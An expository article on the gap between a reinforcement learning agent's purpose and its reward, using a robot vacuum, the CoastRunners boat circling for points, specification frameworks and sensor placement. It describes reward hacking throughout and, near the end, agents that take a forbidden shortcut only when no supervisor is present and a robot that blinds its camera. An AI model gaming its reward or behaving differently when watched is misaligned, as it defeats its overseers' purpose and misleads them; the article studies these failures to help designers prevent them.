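# The gap between what a reinforcement learning agent is for and what its reward makes it do

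## Purpose, reward and behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal called the reward. Engineers have used it to beat champions at Go, steer balloons and control the plasma in fusion reactors. Developers now use it to train large language models in mathematics and programming, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues report in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour.

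The purpose of a reinforcement learning agent is whatever its builders want it to bring about, whether or not anyone has written it down. Training has access only to the reward, which software computes from particular sensors, tests or judges. Purpose and reward usually agree well enough for the method to be useful, but where they differ, training can produce behaviour that scores well and defeats the purpose. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose designers want a clean house with everything where it belongs. The designers reward the robot for having little clutter in view, and it can earn that reward by putting things in the wrong cabinets and under the tables.

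### A vacuum cleaner with one bumper

Suppose some designers want a robot vacuum cleaner to cover the floor of a flat without hitting the furniture. The robot has a bumper on the front but none on the back. This example and the numbers below are invented, but the example follows a hobbyist's anecdote about a Roomba that circulates online without firm documentation. The hardware is realistic enough. *Simulating Coverage Path Planning with Roomba* (Chuchro, 2022) set up floor coverage as a reinforcement learning task, and the sensors that mattered were the Roomba's front bumper sensors.

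The agent is the program that decides what the robot does. Everything else, including the flat, the chairs and the robot's own casing, is part of the environment. The state is the situation at a given moment, including where the robot is, which way it faces and whether anything is touching it. An agent can seldom observe the whole state, and this one has only its sensor readings. An action is something the robot can do next, such as driving forward at some speed, reversing or turning. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and in general it assigns a probability to each action in each situation.

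After every action the environment moves to a new state and the reward function produces a number. The reward function is the rule that turns the measurements at each step into the reward. For the vacuum the designers choose

reward = speed − 10 × (bumper presses),

with speed as a fraction of the maximum. The idea is that a fast robot covers more floor and that a collision should cost as much as ten steps of driving at full speed.

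What training tries to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode (one complete run of the task). Later rewards usually count for less. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the discounted return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a collision fifty steps away takes about 6 points off the return instead of 10. With γ = 0.9 it takes off about 0.05, and the agent will learn almost nothing from it about what to do now. So the discount factor is also a statement about what matters, although people tend to set it for technical reasons.

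Training typically starts from a policy that acts more or less at random. The algorithm runs the policy, records the rewards, and adjusts the policy so that actions which led to higher returns become more probable, often repeating this millions of times. The agent has to keep trying unfamiliar actions (exploration) while using the ones that have already earned rewards (exploitation). At some point the vacuum will reverse across the room by chance. If the return from that episode is better than usual, the algorithm makes reversing more likely, without checking whether the designers would have approved.

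Now compare three policies over an episode of 100 steps, without discounting.

| Policy | Speed | Actual bumps | Bumper presses | Return | Return if every bump counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless forward driving | 1.0 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Careful forward driving | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Careless reversing | 0.9 | 5 | 0 | 90 | 40 |

Careless forward driving earns 100 for speed and loses 50 for its five collisions. Careful driving is slower and loses nothing. Reversing is a little slower than full speed and hits the furniture as often as careless forward driving, but with the end of the robot that has no bumper, so the reward function subtracts nothing and the return is 90. The last column is a simple version of the true return, a measure of how well a behaviour serves the purpose that the agent does not train on. Reversing scores 40 on it. Reversing has the highest return of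 the three policies but serves the purpose worst, since it has as many collisions as careless forward driving and covers less floor.

Discounting leaves the three returns in the same order. With γ = 0.99 and a collision every twenty steps, they are about 35, 44 and 57.

The collisions at the back are a blind spot, meaning an event that matters to the purpose but doesn't change the sensors' readings. Adding a bumper there is an obvious response, and different sensor layouts do change the result. But the table also relies on speed as a proxy for floor covered, which is fair for three policies that wander about the flat in much the same way. Even with a second bumper, a robot that drove at full speed in a small circle on an empty patch of carpet would earn 100, more than any policy in the table, while cleaning only one ring of carpet.

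### The boat race

A real agent has done something very like driving in that circle. Most people take the aim of the computer boat-racing game *CoastRunners* to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes how the company added the game to an internal benchmark for testing reinforcement learning on racing games. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and they trained an agent on it.

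The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and keep knocking over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It did not need to finish the race to score, on average, 20 percent higher than human players.

OpenAI also reports that circling in the lagoon scores higher than is possible by completing the course in the normal way. This is more telling than the comparison with human players, who might score badly for many reasons, including that they are trying to win the race. If no ordinary completion of the course can match the lagoon, then the score itself ranks circling above racing, and a more capable agent trained on the same score would have no reason to return to the course. The mistake was in the assumption about the score, not in the learning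 algorithm.

The assumption was reasonable. The targets lie along the route, so a person trying to finish will hit many of them, and among people the score is probably some indication of how well they race. That relationship held for the kind of play the game's makers had in mind, but during training the agent explored well beyond that kind of play.

DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a case of reward shaping, which means adding intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn, and points out that these rewards changed which policy was optimal. This is right about the effect, but it could wrongly suggest that the researchers added the targets. In OpenAI's account, the targets were part of the game's own scoring, which the researchers used unchanged. A designer can therefore end up with a bad reward function by adopting an existing one.

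The boat also needs a different fix from the reversing vacuum. The vacuum's bumper failed to register collisions, whereas the game registered every target correctly. Better sensing of targets would have changed nothing, because hitting targets was the wrong thing to reward. Clark and Amodei suggested that the agent might have done better by imitating human players, nearly all of whom head for the finish, or with a very small amount of human feedback on its episodes. They offered the feedback only as a possibility.

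This evidence comes from one agent in one game. It shows that a trained agent can behave this way under a reward that competent people thought reasonable, but not how often that happens.

### Wiener's warning

People worried about this mismatch well before anyone had trained a boat. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) appeared when programs that learned to play checkers could already beat the person who had programmed them, after ten to twenty hours of play. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought it likely that learning machines would one day be used to decide when to launch a war. Since nobody could train such a machine on real wars, it would have to learn from war games. If the game's rules for victory did not match what the country actually wanted, Wiener wrote, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points"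 and sacrifice everything else, including national survival. The boat in the lagoon is a harmless example of the same problem. Wiener also gave a commercial example, in which a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner by making bottles that can't be sold.

Wiener advised us to be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine is the one we really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". His advice applied to machines that we cannot effectively interrupt, because they act so quickly and irrevocably that we lack the information to step in before they have finished. *CoastRunners* is not such a case, since anybody can stop a training run and look at the video, and the vacuum mostly isn't either. An imperfect reward is a nuisance when somebody is watching the machine and can turn it off, and becomes more serious as the machine gets harder to watch or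 stop.

### Three specifications

In 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind distinguished between ideal, design and revealed specifications to describe where things can go wrong. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes these as the designers' wishes, the blueprint and the behaviour.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain ideal, design and revealed specifications with the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is a hypothetical description that fully captures what the designer wants. In this case, the mug should get from one place to another within a certain time, without it or anything else breaking. The design specification is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or for putting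 the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot does once it is in use. The first two already differ, because the formula does not penalise the robot for breaking the mug.

In both stories above, the gap is between the ideal specification and the design specification. The vacuum's designers wanted it to avoid collisions but wrote a penalty for presses of the front bumper. OpenAI wanted its agent to finish the race but used a score for hitting targets. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) calls this gap misspecification and treats it as a mistake by the designer. It counts the training environment and the learning algorithm, as well as the reward function, as part of what the designer specifies. "Mistake" is a little harsh, given that Rudner and Toner regard the design specification as typically an imperfect proxy for the ideal one. They note that complex aims are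 hard to put into simple equations, and that a system may meet situations its designer didn't foresee.

A different gap, between the design and the revealed specification, appears when the agent does something other than what its reward favours. Often the agent has just not learned very well. For example, a half-trained vacuum that drives forward carelessly collects a reward of 50 when 90 is available. A more troubling version is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent trained on a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

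The third gap, between the ideal and the revealed specification, is the one the owner of the flat will notice. It is the combined result of the other two, so the owner can't tell from it alone which of them is responsible. The other two can even cancel out. Suppose a vacuum has never discovered reversing and has settled into careful forward driving. It earns 70 points when it could earn 90, but it serves the purpose best of the three policies. If the designers train it for longer and it discovers reversing, its return will rise and its behaviour will match the design, but it will no longer do what they wanted.

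The revealed specification is also the hardest of the three to identify, because it depends on the environment in which the agent is observed. Shah and colleagues define it as the objective that best describes what actually happens, and point out that under their definition of a goal, the same system may fit different goals in different environments, so there is no unique answer. In an empty hall, the reversing vacuum would cover the floor and hit nothing, and someone who had only seen it there would say it was doing what its designers wanted.

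### A flawed reward and a behaviour that exploits it

Reward misspecification means that a reinforcement learning agent's reward function ranks some behaviours differently from the agent's purpose. Reward hacking, which many authors call specification gaming, is behaviour that gains reward through such a difference at the purpose's expense. Misspecification and hacking are easily confused. Shah and colleagues, for example, say that a discrepancy between the ideal and the design objective leads to "outer misalignment or specification gaming", which barely distinguishes the flaw from its exploitation.

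Misspecification is a property of the reward function, whereas reward hacking is a property of what an agent does. The vacuum's reward is misspecified as soon as the designers write it down, and the table above shows this without any training. Whether hacking follows depends on what the agent can do and which behaviours training finds. The robot in Chuchro's task can only turn or drive forward, so if it were given the reward from the example, it could not collect 90 points by reversing, even though the reward function would have the same flaw.

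Misspecification must be far more common than hacking, because nearly every practical reward is a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the purpose, and many proxies work well. An agent's good behaviour so far doesn't prove that its reward is well specified, since the agent may not yet have found a way to exploit a flaw in it.

Dharna and colleagues sort reward hacking into two groups. In one, the reward itself is flawed, and the agent maximises it by behaviour that is valid under the scoring rules, as the boat did. In the other, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment is too loosely constrained, and the agent avoids doing the task as intended by exploiting a glitch or an omission. Rudner and Toner mention simulated robots that exploited bugs in their simulator to "surf" on boxes, which is physically impossible. Dharna and colleagues concede that the boundary is fuzzy, since the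 reward and the environment specify the task jointly. A reward that ranks surfing above walking normally is still misspecified under the definition just given. The grouping is useful mainly because it suggests whether to repair the reward or the simulator.

The gap between purpose and reward also arises in animal training. Rudner and Toner retell the story of a captive dolphin in Mississippi whose handler rewarded it with fish for bringing in trash. The dolphin began storing trash in a corner of its habitat and tearing off small pieces, each of which got it another fish. The handler presumably wanted a clean pool but was rewarding the dolphin for each piece of trash, however small.

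A surprising behaviour is not always reward hacking. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first suspected was an operator's error. It was a shoulder hit on the fifth line of the board, and Go players learn to make that move on the third or fourth. AlphaGo won the game. Dharna and colleagues attribute discoveries like this one and exploits like the boat's to the same optimisation process, and both did lie outside what people would have tried. Both also scored highly, so the score can't be used to tell them apart. The difference is that AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win at Go, whereas OpenAI did not want its boat to go round in circles on fire.

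## Stating the purpose before writing a reward

The designers of the vacuum cleaner went straight from a vague wish to a formula. If they had first written down what they wanted, they might have noticed that people don't buy vacuum cleaners for their speed, and that scratching a table leg with the back of the robot is as bad as scratching it with the front.

### Outcomes, limits and trade-offs

In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox says that reward design has no best practices yet and sketches some possible ones. In this sketch, the designer starts with the simplest set of outcomes that distinguishes degrees of success and failure, and finds a version of each that can be added up step by step over an episode. The next step is to write a formula with adjustable weights, preferably a plain weighted sum, and adjust the weights until the formula ranks outcomes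 as the designer would. The designer then evaluates the result and may have to return to an earlier step.

Knox's main rule is to specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them. Suppose an agent on a grid has to reach a goal square as quickly as possible. With a reward of −1 per step until it arrives, maximizing the return minimizes the time taken, which is what the designer wants. A reward that looks just as sensible, 1 for every step towards the goal and 0 for any other step, lets the agent step away and back forever, collecting a point each time it steps back, so it has no reason to arrive.

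Outcomes can be hard to tell apart from methods. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, suggest listing every objective that comes to mind and asking why each one matters, until the answers stop leading to anything more basic. On a car journey, avoiding traffic and roadworks matters because it saves time, and avoiding tolls matters because it saves money. In the vacuum's case, speed would come off the list because it is only a means to a clean flat.

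The designer then needs something measurable for each basic objective, such as trip duration in seconds. Shi and Knox assume that suitable measurements exist, and say that otherwise the designer may consider redefining the objective. Doing so can narrow the agent's purpose to what the designer already knows how to measure. In their own example, they measure collisions by peak acceleration or jerk, which might barely change if a car slowly pushed over a cyclist. It seems better to keep the original objective on the list and note that nothing measures it yet.

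Limits are easy to forget because designers take them for granted. In the doctoral thesis *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) imagines someone who rewards a self-driving car for arriving and punishes it for crashing, then finds it driving on the shoulder because nothing in the reward discouraged that. Similarly, the owner of a robot vacuum would want it to stay away from the stairs, even if there were a lot of carpet to clean at the bottom.

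Ranking outcomes is not enough to specify a trade-off, because outcomes are uncertain. Knox describes a driving reward under which a successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. These outcomes are in the right order, but a trip with a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. That is higher than the return for staying parked, although hardly anyone would accept such a high risk of crashing. So the designer has to write down how much risk is acceptable and in exchange for what. These statements can later be used to test whether a reward ranks behaviours correctly.

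Even a very careful description doesn't guarantee a good reward. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) had a language model write reward functions for pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and highway driving. They compared how each one ranked 500 trajectories, which are records of what an agent did and what happened, with the ranking from a known reference reward. Giving the model an extremely detailed description of the reference reward often produced no closer match than giving it no description. Their own method did better. Two language models discuss what matters and settle on a few measurable features, and then a person or a model sets the features' weights by choosing between pairs of imagined outcomes. Because the researchers already knew the reference reward, the experiments tested whether a method could recover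 a definite objective, which real designers may not have.

### A measure that stays out of training

Once the designers have written down the purpose, they can build a measure of true return. For the vacuum, they might hang a camera from the ceiling of a test flat and score each run by the floor covered, minus a penalty for every collision, front or rear. They would use this score to judge policies and never pass it to the learning algorithm.

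If the camera's score became the reward, training could exploit the camera's errors too. A policy that bumped into things in a dark corner would score well, and the designers would have no independent measurement to reveal the problem. If they keep the camera out of training, they can plot both scores side by side. When the vacuum learns to reverse, they will see its training return rise and its true return fall.

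Knox recommends a plot of this kind for agents whose reward includes shaping, but reports that researchers seldom separate shaping rewards from true ones. Knox and colleagues examined in detail eight papers on autonomous driving that used shaping, and none made the separation explicit. Three of the papers reported performance as accumulated reward, which could rise while the driving got worse.

The true return doesn't have to use the same discount factor as training either. Driving software often takes ten steps a second, and at that rate γ = 0.99 reduces the weight of an event 23 seconds away to a tenth. This may help the algorithm learn, but a crash is just as bad for passengers if it happens half a minute later. Knox advises against discounting when measuring performance on any task that has a definite end.

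*RDA* (2026) includes the separation in its definition of reward design. A learning algorithm L turns an environment E and a reward function R into a policy, and a score function S rates the policy's behaviour against an instruction I. The aim is to find the reward function

R* = the R that maximises S(L(E, R), I).

Here the reward affects the score only through the behaviour it produces, but the formula also suggests how a held-out measure can become unreliable. Designers who try hundreds of reward functions and keep the one with the highest score have optimised the score too, only more slowly. They may end up with the policy that bumps into things in the dark corner, so somebody should still watch some of the runs.

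### The designer's objective and the agent's reward

Designers who have a good measure of true return may still have reason to train on a different reward. Sometimes they can't use the measure in training, for example because it depends on a camera in the laboratory and the robot is in somebody's flat. Even when the measure is available at every step, training on a different reward can produce better results by that measure.

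Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, borrowed the idea from evolution. A fitness function scores an agent's whole life, while the agent learns from a reward that may be different. In one of their experiments, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for every step it was not hungry. Drinking did not add to its fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty.

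The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving a value to every combination of hunger and thirst. Many led to higher fitness than any reward based on hunger alone, and all of those penalised thirst when the agent was hungry. The best gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so thirst lowered a hungry agent's reward by 0.04. With a much larger penalty, the agent kept itself watered but didn't eat often enough. The learning algorithm would eventually have found the best behaviour without the penalty, but the penalty helped because the agent had only one life in which to learn.

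A later experiment produced a larger difference. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) put a simulated bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one. Whenever the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird could see a worm only when standing on it, and it planned as if its current observation were all it needed to know, so it could not keep track of which corridors it had just checked. The designer's objective was the number of worms eaten. The researchers measured worms eaten per step over 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 trials. The last column converts these averages into totals.

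| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Plans, with the designer's objective as its reward | 0.0000086 | 1.7 |
| Plans, with the best alternative reward found | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Keeps track of the corridors it has checked | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

With the designer's own objective as its reward, the bird did far worse than one moving at random. Presumably it found a worm by luck and kept going back to the same place, which is the one place where the next worm never appears. The best alternative reward was

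0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Most of this reward is for doing something the bird hasn't done lately. That sends it round the corridors, and it comes across worms on the way.

Sorg calls the general task the optimal reward problem. Given a particular agent and environment, the designer looks for the agent reward that leads to the highest expected return on the designer's objective. Sorg gives the example of a chess program that gets a reward for taking the opponent's queen, although the designer only wants it to win.

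Knox's rule about outcomes still holds for the statement of purpose and the true return, even when the agent's reward breaks it by encouraging the agent to quench thirst or avoid repetition, neither of which is an outcome the designer wants. Singh and colleagues could identify a good thirst penalty only because they had a fitness function that left thirst out.

The bird's reward is deliberately misspecified to suit that particular bird. In a companion experiment, Sorg and colleagues let the bird see the worm but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. An alternative reward helped a great deal when that limit was intermediate. At eight steps or more, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, no alternative could improve on the designer's objective. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, alternative rewards have no advantage for agents without such limits. A designer who replaces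 the agent with a more capable one should therefore reconsider any hints in the reward. A weak chess program may benefit from a reward for capturing queens, but a stronger one might become so good at capturing them that it fails to win, just as the boat failed to finish.

### Purposes that no reward can express

For some purposes, no reward of the usual kind is right. This contradicts a common reading of the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts the hypothesis among the field's dogmas.

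The usual reward is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues asked which tasks such a reward can express, and considered three kinds. A designer might specify a set of acceptable policies. The designer might instead rank policies, perhaps calling some excellent and others unacceptable while leaving the rest unranked, or rank trajectories, for example "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least get to the halfway point within twenty". The researchers proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express in some environments.

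For example, suppose a hospital robot goes back and forth between a hall and a passage, and in each it can keep to the left or to the right. The staff don't mind which side it chooses as long as it keeps to the same side in both, so that they know where to walk. The state includes only whether the robot is in the hall or the passage.

Let h(L) be the total discounted reward that the robot collects in the hall if it always keeps left there, and define h(R), p(L) and p(R) in the same way for the hall and the passage. The robot's choice of side has no effect on where it goes next, so the return of a policy is just the sum of its two parts. Keeping left in both places, for instance, has the return V(L,L) = h(L) + p(L). It follows that

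V(L,L) + V(R,R) = h(L) + p(L) + h(R) + p(R) = V(L,R) + V(R,L).

If both matching policies are optimal, with return V*, then the returns of the two mixed policies also add up to 2V*. Neither return can be greater than V*, so both equal V*, and the mixed policies are optimal too. A weaker requirement, that each matching policy have a higher return than each mixed one, is also impossible to meet, because it would make the left side of the equation greater than the right.

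Abel and colleagues' own two-state example requires a different action in each state, and swapping the names of the actions in one state turns it into this one. Skalse and Abate give a more general result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024). A set of policies can be exactly the optimal ones for some Markov reward only if each state has a list of permitted actions and the set consists of all the policies that keep to those lists. "The same side in both places" can't be written as a separate list for each place. "Play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" can't be written as a list of permitted actions either, so no Markov reward makes it the only optimal policy.

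It is hard to say how often this matters in practice. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in very small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward, and the proportion that could fell as the policies in a set became less alike. But people don't choose their purposes at random, and neither the vacuum nor the boat is an example of this problem. The vacuum would have done much better with a reward for covering the floor and a penalty for each collision, and the boat with a reward for finishing quickly.

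The same paper also shows that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so the designers need to know where the agent will work. If the environment is finite and they know it completely, an efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward or establish that none exists.

### When a single reward is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions under which a suitable reward does exist. They start from preferences between histories, meaning whole sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. They proved that these preferences correspond to a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, if and only if they satisfy five conditions. Four of these come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

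- Completeness: the designer can compare any two gambles, even if the verdict is indifference.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a gamble between A and C is at least as good as a gamble between B and C with the same odds.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

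Under the remaining condition, temporal γ-indifference, putting the same step at the front of two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by some number from 0 to 1. An earlier step can weaken or cancel a preference about what comes later, but can't reverse it. The hospital staff's preference breaks this condition because they want the robot to keep to the same side in the passage as it just did in the hall, so changing the earlier step reverses which side they prefer.

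Preferences that satisfy only the first four conditions can still be expressed as a reward, though not a Markov one. Those conditions guarantee a utility u for every history, so the reward for a new step can be the utility of the history with that step minus the utility without it. These differences add up to the utility of the whole history. In the hospital, the state needs only one more fact, which side the robot used last, and the robot gets a point whenever its next choice matches. The equation above no longer applies, because the reward in the passage now depends on what happened in the hall.

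Some researchers prefer to give the agent several rewards. Vamplew and colleagues argued in 2017 that aligning an AI system with human values is a problem with several objectives, and *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, a post by researchers who favour the approach, treats human values as plural. A weighted sum can still combine several measures, such as floor covered and collisions, into one number, so plural values alone don't show that the agent needs several rewards. The stronger argument is that some purposes can't be captured by any weighted sum. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some collection of Markov rewards can pick out any set of deterministic policies, which are policies that don't choose at random. For the hospital robot, one reward could count left-hand trips through the hall minus left-hand trips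 through the passage, and another could count the reverse. If the robot visits the two equally often, the only deterministic policies that keep both totals from falling below zero are those that use the same side in both places.

Bowling and colleagues reply that gaining the extra expressive power means breaking at least one of the five conditions. Limits on averages are an example. Suppose the vacuum's owner wants as much floor covered as possible, with no more than one collision per run on average. Policy A covers 60 square metres with one collision, and policy B covers 100 with two. Only A is within the limit, so A is better. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin before each run and stays in its dock on heads. With A it averages 30 square metres and half a collision, and with B it averages 50 square metres and one collision. Both are within the limit, so B is now better, which violates independence.

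Giving the agent more memory doesn't solve this, because the limit applies to an average over runs and no single history can satisfy or break it. But the owner may not care about averages. If the limit is one collision in any run, the state can include the number of collisions so far, and the reward can subtract a large amount for the second. This is a large penalty rather than an absolute ban, which would violate continuity. A large penalty may be what most owners mean anyway, because the only way to be certain of avoiding collisions is to leave the robot in its dock.

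Bowling and colleagues treat one case of risk aversion in a similar way. An agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1. If its designer dislikes variable totals strongly enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it got before, so that the total is always 1. To do that, it must remember the first number. Bowling and colleagues argue that adding this number to the state allows a single reward to express the designer's preference again.

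The extra memory can make learning harder because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Abel and colleagues doubt that an agent could learn from rewards that depend on history in an arbitrary way. Designers therefore have to choose a few facts worth remembering, such as whether the vacuum has already hit something on this run, and the robot can only remember collisions it detects.

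## Choosing what to measure and where to put the sensors

A robot's sensors can inform the policy, which chooses the robot's actions, and they can supply the measurements used to compute the reward. The robot vacuum's front bumper does both. When the vacuum hits a chair, the policy can use the signal from the bumper to back away, and the reward function subtracts 10 points.

Other sensors serve only the policy or only the reward. Many robot vacuums have a sensor underneath that detects stairs, and the policy can use it even if the reward has no term for stairs. Conversely, designers could fix vibration sensors to the furniture in a test flat and use them to count collisions for the reward during training. The policy would never receive those readings, which would be unavailable in the flats where the robot later works.

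Designers can easily add a sensor for the wrong job. If they fit a rear bumper but connect it only to the policy, the robot can tell when it has backed into something, but reversing still earns 90, so the reward doesn't discourage it. The robot might even learn to free itself sooner and reverse faster. If they connect the bumper only to the reward, reversing no longer earns as much, and the robot can learn to drive forwards even though it can't react to any particular collision behind it.

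### Sensors that guide the policy

Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja (2024), in *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?*, studied where to put an agent's sensors in a POMDP, a decision problem in which the agent can't observe the whole state. In their simplest example, an agent starts at random on one of eight squares of a three-by-three grid and has to reach the ninth, in the bottom right corner. With a sensor on every square, the agent always knows where it is and needs 2.25 steps on average.

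Two sensors are enough to match that if they are on the two squares directly above the goal. The agent goes right until it detects a sensor and then goes down. With sensors on the middle and right-hand squares of the top row instead, the best possible average is 2.75 steps. Both layouts use the same hardware, but in the better one the agent can tell from each reading which way to go.

Another of their examples has five positions in a row, with the goal in the middle. A sensor that reports the agent's distance from the goal has two possible readings, and so does one that reports which side of the goal the agent is on. Knowing the side is as good as knowing the exact position, but knowing the distance is much less useful because the agent still has to guess which way to walk.

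Konsta and colleagues call the general task the optimal observability problem. The task is to decide whether, in a given environment and with a limited number of different readings, readings can be assigned to states so that some policy meets a target for the expected cost. They proved that the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. It becomes decidable for agents without memory. If such an agent must also do the same thing every time it gets the same reading, the problem is NP-complete, and no known method stays fast as environments grow. So designers of real robots will mostly have to try a few layouts and compare them.

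All this assumes that the reward does not depend on where the sensors are. The agent in the grid loses reward for every step whether or not a sensor is nearby, so the sensor layout does not change the penalty for a long route. But when sensors feed the reward, moving them changes which behaviour scores best.

### The vacuum with more bumpers

With only a front bumper, careless reversing earned 90 and careful driving earned 70. A rear bumper connected to the reward would register all five collisions and reduce the reward for reversing to 90 − 50 = 40, which is less than careful driving earns.

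It is the best option only until the robot finds another gap in its bumper coverage. Suppose the robot learns to drive forwards at full speed and scrape the furniture with its sides, where it has no bumpers. Five scrapes in 100 steps bring no penalty, so its total reward is 100.

| Policy | Front bumper only | Front and rear bumpers | Bumpers all round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless forward driving | 50 | 50 | 50 |
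| Careful forward driving | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Careless reversing | 90 | 40 | 40 |
| Full speed with side scrapes | 100 | 100 | 50 |

Scraping would also have earned 100 under the original layout. Reversing was the exploit that training happened to find first, and a designer who fixes exploits one at a time may spend a long time adding bumpers. Bumpers on every side would still not stop a robot from circling on an empty patch of carpet.

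An imperfect sensor can be enough. When the rear bumper registers a fraction p of collisions, reversing earns 90 − 50p, which is less than 70 if p is above 0.4. Side bumpers would have to register more than 60 percent of scrapes. But p depends on how the robot hits things, and training will favour the collisions that register least, such as a slow push with the edge of the bumper. So the designers should measure p on the policies that training produces, not only on collisions they stage themselves.

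Listing every way a reading could improve without the purpose being served, and then covering each one, is better than waiting for exploits. The vacuum could reduce its bumper presses by hitting things with an uncovered part, pushing too gently to close the switch, driving with a sock jammed in the bumper, or staying away from furniture and leaving the floor around it dirty. If the robot calculates its speed from the turning of its wheels, it could also raise its speed reading by spinning them on a slippery patch. More bumpers would address only some of these problems. Detecting the dirty floor near the furniture requires measuring cleaning.

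Nobody can be sure that such a list is complete, so it helps to know which omissions matter most. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) considers a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. In this example, a proxy reward is hackable exactly when it and the true reward rank some two sets of rooms in opposite orders. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning just the attic then has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2.

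If the attic were really worth 3, the same proxy would not be hackable, because any set of rooms that included the attic would be worth more than any set that left it out. This is a weak guarantee, since the robot would still have no reason to clean the other two rooms. But it suggests that designers should compare the value of what a sensor misses with the value of what it measures. A blind spot is most dangerous when the agent can raise the sensor's reading slightly by sacrificing a lot of value that the sensor doesn't cover.

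### How readings go wrong

An agent can block the sensor that its reward depends on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) imagines an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes, so it closes its eyes. Because the camera is part of the robot, the robot controls what the camera sees. Capping the reward would not help, because keeping its eyes closed earns the robot only the normal maximum. Rewarding it instead for each mess it cleans up could lead it to make more messes.

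In principle, the designers could keep the same camera and write a better reward, because some reward function based on the robot's actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective. For example, it could account for a coffee stain that was on the carpet just before the robot shut its eyes and that nobody has cleaned since. But according to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, such a function often involves complicated long-term dependencies that make it prohibitively hard to use. A camera on the office wall would be much simpler.

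Coverage can also be intermittent. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small grid environments in which the agent receives a reward while a hidden performance function measures what the designers want. In one of them, a short cut to the goal crosses a square where the agent loses 30 points if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half of all episodes, and the agent can tell which ones. The agent maximises its reward by taking the short cut whenever the supervisor is away, although the designers want it to go the long way round every time. Leike and colleagues compare this to diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

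Here it would be better if the agent could not tell whether the supervisor was present. It would then lose an average of 15 points by taking the shortcut. Since it loses 1 point per step, it would take a detour of up to 14 extra steps instead. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections for this reason. They also warn that some signs of supervision may be unavoidable, such as differences between a test environment and the place where the agent will be used.

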